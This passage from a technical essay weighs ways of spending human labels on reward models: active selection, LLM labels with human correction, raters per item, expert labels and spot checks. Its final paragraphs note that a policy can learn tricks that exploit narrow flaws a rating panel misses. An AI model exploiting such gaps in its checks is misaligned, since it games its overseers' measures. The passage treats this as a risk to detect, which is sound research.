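$$\text{one model: } \frac{a}{10{,}000} \qquad\qquad \text{average of five: } \frac{1}{5}\times\frac{a}{2{,}000} = \frac{a}{10{,}000}$$

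Averaging the five models recovers only the precision that the team lost by dividing the labels. In practice, splitting the labels may work less well than pooling them, because some qualities are too rare to learn from 2,000 comparisons. If few comparisons involve invented court cases, all five models may miss that fault, and averaging them won't correct it. Wolf and colleagues got their best result from one model trained on the pooled labels of four rounds.

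Training all five models on all 10,000 labels can still help, because averaging reduces errors from random starting values, though not errors from the shared labels.

Labels used for weighting and checking don't have this problem, because every evaluator can judge the same comparisons. With 500 labels, a team can measure the accuracy of each of 33 evaluators as precisely as if it were measuring only one. But the highest of the 33 scores is likely to overstate that evaluator's accuracy, so the team needs new labels to measure it. If all 33 were right 80% of the time and made unrelated errors, the best would appear to be right about 84% of the time.

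### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active selection of comparisons for humans to label has had disappointing results for reward models. It chooses the comparisons whose labels should improve the reward model most, often those on which an ensemble disagrees. The motivation is that labeling at random seems wasteful when a panel already agrees on most comparisons.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether selecting which comparisons to label makes a reward model more accurate, using 92,858 human comparisons of summaries. They hid the labels and used each method to reveal 4,096 of them, selecting each from 16 random candidates. One method selected the comparison whose outcome the model predicted with the least certainty, and another selected the one on which the ensemble disagreed most. Neither produced a significantly more accurate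 reward model than random selection.

One reason is that a comparison may be hard to predict because people disagree about it, and then one more label adds little information. Disagreement within the ensemble should avoid this problem, but it predicted the model's errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that their reward models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. A more varied ensemble might do better.

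Simulated raters can make active selection look better than it is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. Its own active method usually matched or beat the alternatives when simulated raters supplied the labels, but no active method beat its random version when crowdworkers did, possibly because the workers disagreed with one another.

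In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, active selection also brought no consistent gain when policies of up to 7 billion parameters learned directly from machine preferences, and each round took about 20 times as long. But it did prevent some runs from collapsing. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points of general ability when trained on randomly selected harmlessness comparisons, and almost nothing when the comparisons were actively selected.

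Choosing responses that differ clearly in quality has worked better. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, drew on 30 models for responses to each prompt, chose two to compare, and had an LLM label the pair. They then trained a policy and a separate reward model on the results. The table gives the gain over the starting model, in points:

| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
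|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With the last two rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, a saving of at least five-sixths. The saving was closer to a third for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. An LLM supplied all the labels, and the savings may not be the same with people.

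A simple calculation suggests why clear differences help. Suppose responses differ in one feature by an amount x, and the reward model has to learn the feature's weight w, so that the score gap is wx. If p is the resulting probability that a rater prefers the first response, the information about w in one label is

$$I = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

When a reward model has only one feature to weigh, comparing two responses with the same amount of that feature gives no information about its weight. The most informative comparison is one in which about 92% of raters prefer the same response. If the responses differ much more than that, the label is so predictable that it adds little. Real reward models learn many features at once and need close comparisons to learn how one quality trades off against another, so a dataset of only clear differences would probably miss some of these tradeoffs.

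There is some contrary evidence on close pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records. Their version also favours informative pairings, and it significantly beat random pairing when labels were scarce.

### Sending likely mistakes to people

A team can also let an LLM label everything and have people correct its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in five steps:

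1. GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same comparisons. A wide gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice suggests that the label is right, while a small or negative gap suggests a mistake.
3. The program reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful ones.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the confident machine labels.
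5. The cycle repeats, for up to five rounds in the main experiments.

People labelled 6% of the comparisons in the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, a set of summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with the starting model's:

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
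| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right comparisons for humans to label may account for only part of the gain. The method also counts each human label several times and drops doubtful machine labels. After five rounds, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF was 87.7% with those two steps and 75.8% without them. The random baseline is described as mixing human labels with GPT-4o's, so it probably lacked both steps.

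Xu and colleagues' best reward model in the RLTHF experiment agreed with a surprisingly high 91.8% of the human labels on HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues reached only 72.6% on a helpfulness dataset from Anthropic after training on its original human labels. The "human" labels in the RLTHF experiment may have been more consistent than ordinary annotators' judgements. If so, a real project would need human labels for more than 6% or 7% of the data.

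*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests using many more human labels. It recommends measuring the machine's error rate, setting aside enough human labels to correct that share of the data, and adding a buffer for errors that the checking model misses. By that rule, a machine that mislabels 25% of 100,000 comparisons would require at least 25,000 human labels. A buffer of 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in performance on four of six datasets. Xu and colleagues could use fewer human labels than there were machine errors because their reward model generalised from each correction to similar comparisons, which works only for mistakes that follow a pattern.

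### More comparisons or more raters

For estimating an average, such as a panel's accuracy, one label on each of many items is better than several labels on fewer. If items vary with variance s, raters vary around each item's average with variance t, and the team can afford B labels with K raters per item, then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{sK + t}{B}$$

For a fixed number of labels, raising K, the number of raters per item, always makes the estimate worse. When s equals t, using five raters per item instead of one triples the variance. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2.

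For training, too, it is usually better to collect one label on each of several comparisons than several labels on the same one. If raters choose the wrong response 25% of the time at random, three labels on three different comparisons are worth about 0.75 error-free labels. A majority vote of three raters on one comparison is wrong 16% of the time and is worth about 0.47 error-free labels.

Several raters per item become necessary when the team wants to know how divided people are. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests that compare a model that matches human opinion with a distorted version of it. They looked for the smallest number of labels that would reveal a significant difference:

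| Dataset | Comparing majority answers | Comparing full splits of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 labels, 1 rater per item | 250 labels, 40 raters per item |
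| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 labels, 100 raters per item | 250 labels, 240 raters per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that teams interested in the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. A team shouldn't copy the best settings in the table directly, because the last one amounts to a single tweet with 240 raters, which can't show how a reward behaves on varied prompts. The best settings in the simulation also depended on the purpose. The narrowest confidence interval on the same measure came from using between one and eight raters per item.

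A model that learns to predict opinion can work with fewer raters per item because it also learns from similar items. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed number of labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. On each of three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first.

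The number of different people matters too. If five people each supply 200 labels, one unusually harsh rater affects a fifth of the total. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' individual habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety dataset for one measure, and the total budget also rose.

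Relabelling is most useful when a label conflicts with other good evidence. Suppose a panel is right 95% of the time on the comparisons it is confident about, and a rater is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the rater is wrong 83% of the time, so a second opinion is worth paying for. If an expert correctly settles every disagreement, the panel's measured accuracy rises from 77% to 96%. This is one point above its true accuracy of 95%, because the rater and the panel are sometimes wrong together. The overestimate would be larger if both tended to believe the same confidently stated falsehoods, so the expert should also relabel a random sample of the comparisons on which they agree.

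### Where experts are needed

Crowdworkers can't provide reliable checking labels for every domain. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit on how many expert labels machine judges can replace also applies to crowdworkers. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the policy, even unlimited crowd labels can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

Reliability can vary widely within a single domain. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs on 21 qualities ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. If the correlations between machine and expert verdicts were similar to these scores, machine verdicts would add about 3% to the effective number of expert labels at the low end and almost quadruple it at the high end. A team could rely on the panel for some qualities and pay experts for almost every judgement on others. Liu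 and colleagues found that giving annotators search engines and LLM assistants also helps.

Moving experts' time from areas where machine verdicts are reliable to areas where they are not saves only a modest share of labels. Kim considers two groups of 500 responses, in which machine verdicts explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. To match 200 ordinary human labels, the best plan uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. When machine verdicts explained 80% of the variation in one group and 10% in the other, the saving was still at most 12.9%.

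### Why people must check comparisons on which the panel agrees

If people label only the disputed comparisons, they miss every error that the whole panel shares. In Kohli's test on MNLI, a human label on a disputed item was about four times as likely to expose an error as one on a unanimous item. But labelling every disputed item would still have left 29 errors among the 319 unanimous answers.

For measuring accuracy, agreed comparisons deserve most of the labels simply because there are more of them. Take a panel that agrees on 80% of comparisons and is wrong on 5% of those, while its majority is wrong on 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 12%. With 600 labels, and with each group weighted by its share of the data, the margin of error is:

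| Labels on agreed comparisons | Labels on disputed comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 120 | 2.3 points |
| 384 | 216 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 400 | 2.6 points |
| 0 | 600 | Unknown |

Dividing the labels in proportion to the data (first row), as random sampling would on average, works almost as well as the best division (second row). Concentrating the labels on disputed comparisons makes the estimate worse. With no labels on agreed comparisons, the team can't estimate the overall error rate.

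A small spot check gives only weak reassurance. Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, taken from those where the reward model most strongly supports GPT-4o's label. In a dataset of 90,000 comparisons, that would be fewer than 90 labels. Even if all 90 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The check would catch a serious misunderstanding of the instructions but could easily miss a narrow flaw that a policy could exploit.

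A few hundred random labels collected before training also can't be relied on to find such a flaw. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the original policy used one of the known tricks in only about one response in 9,000. A random sample of 680 responses would have about a 7% chance of including at least one that used a trick. If training then made the trick appear in half of the policy's responses, ten labels on new responses would almost certainly reveal it, even if the whole panel still gave those responses top marks.
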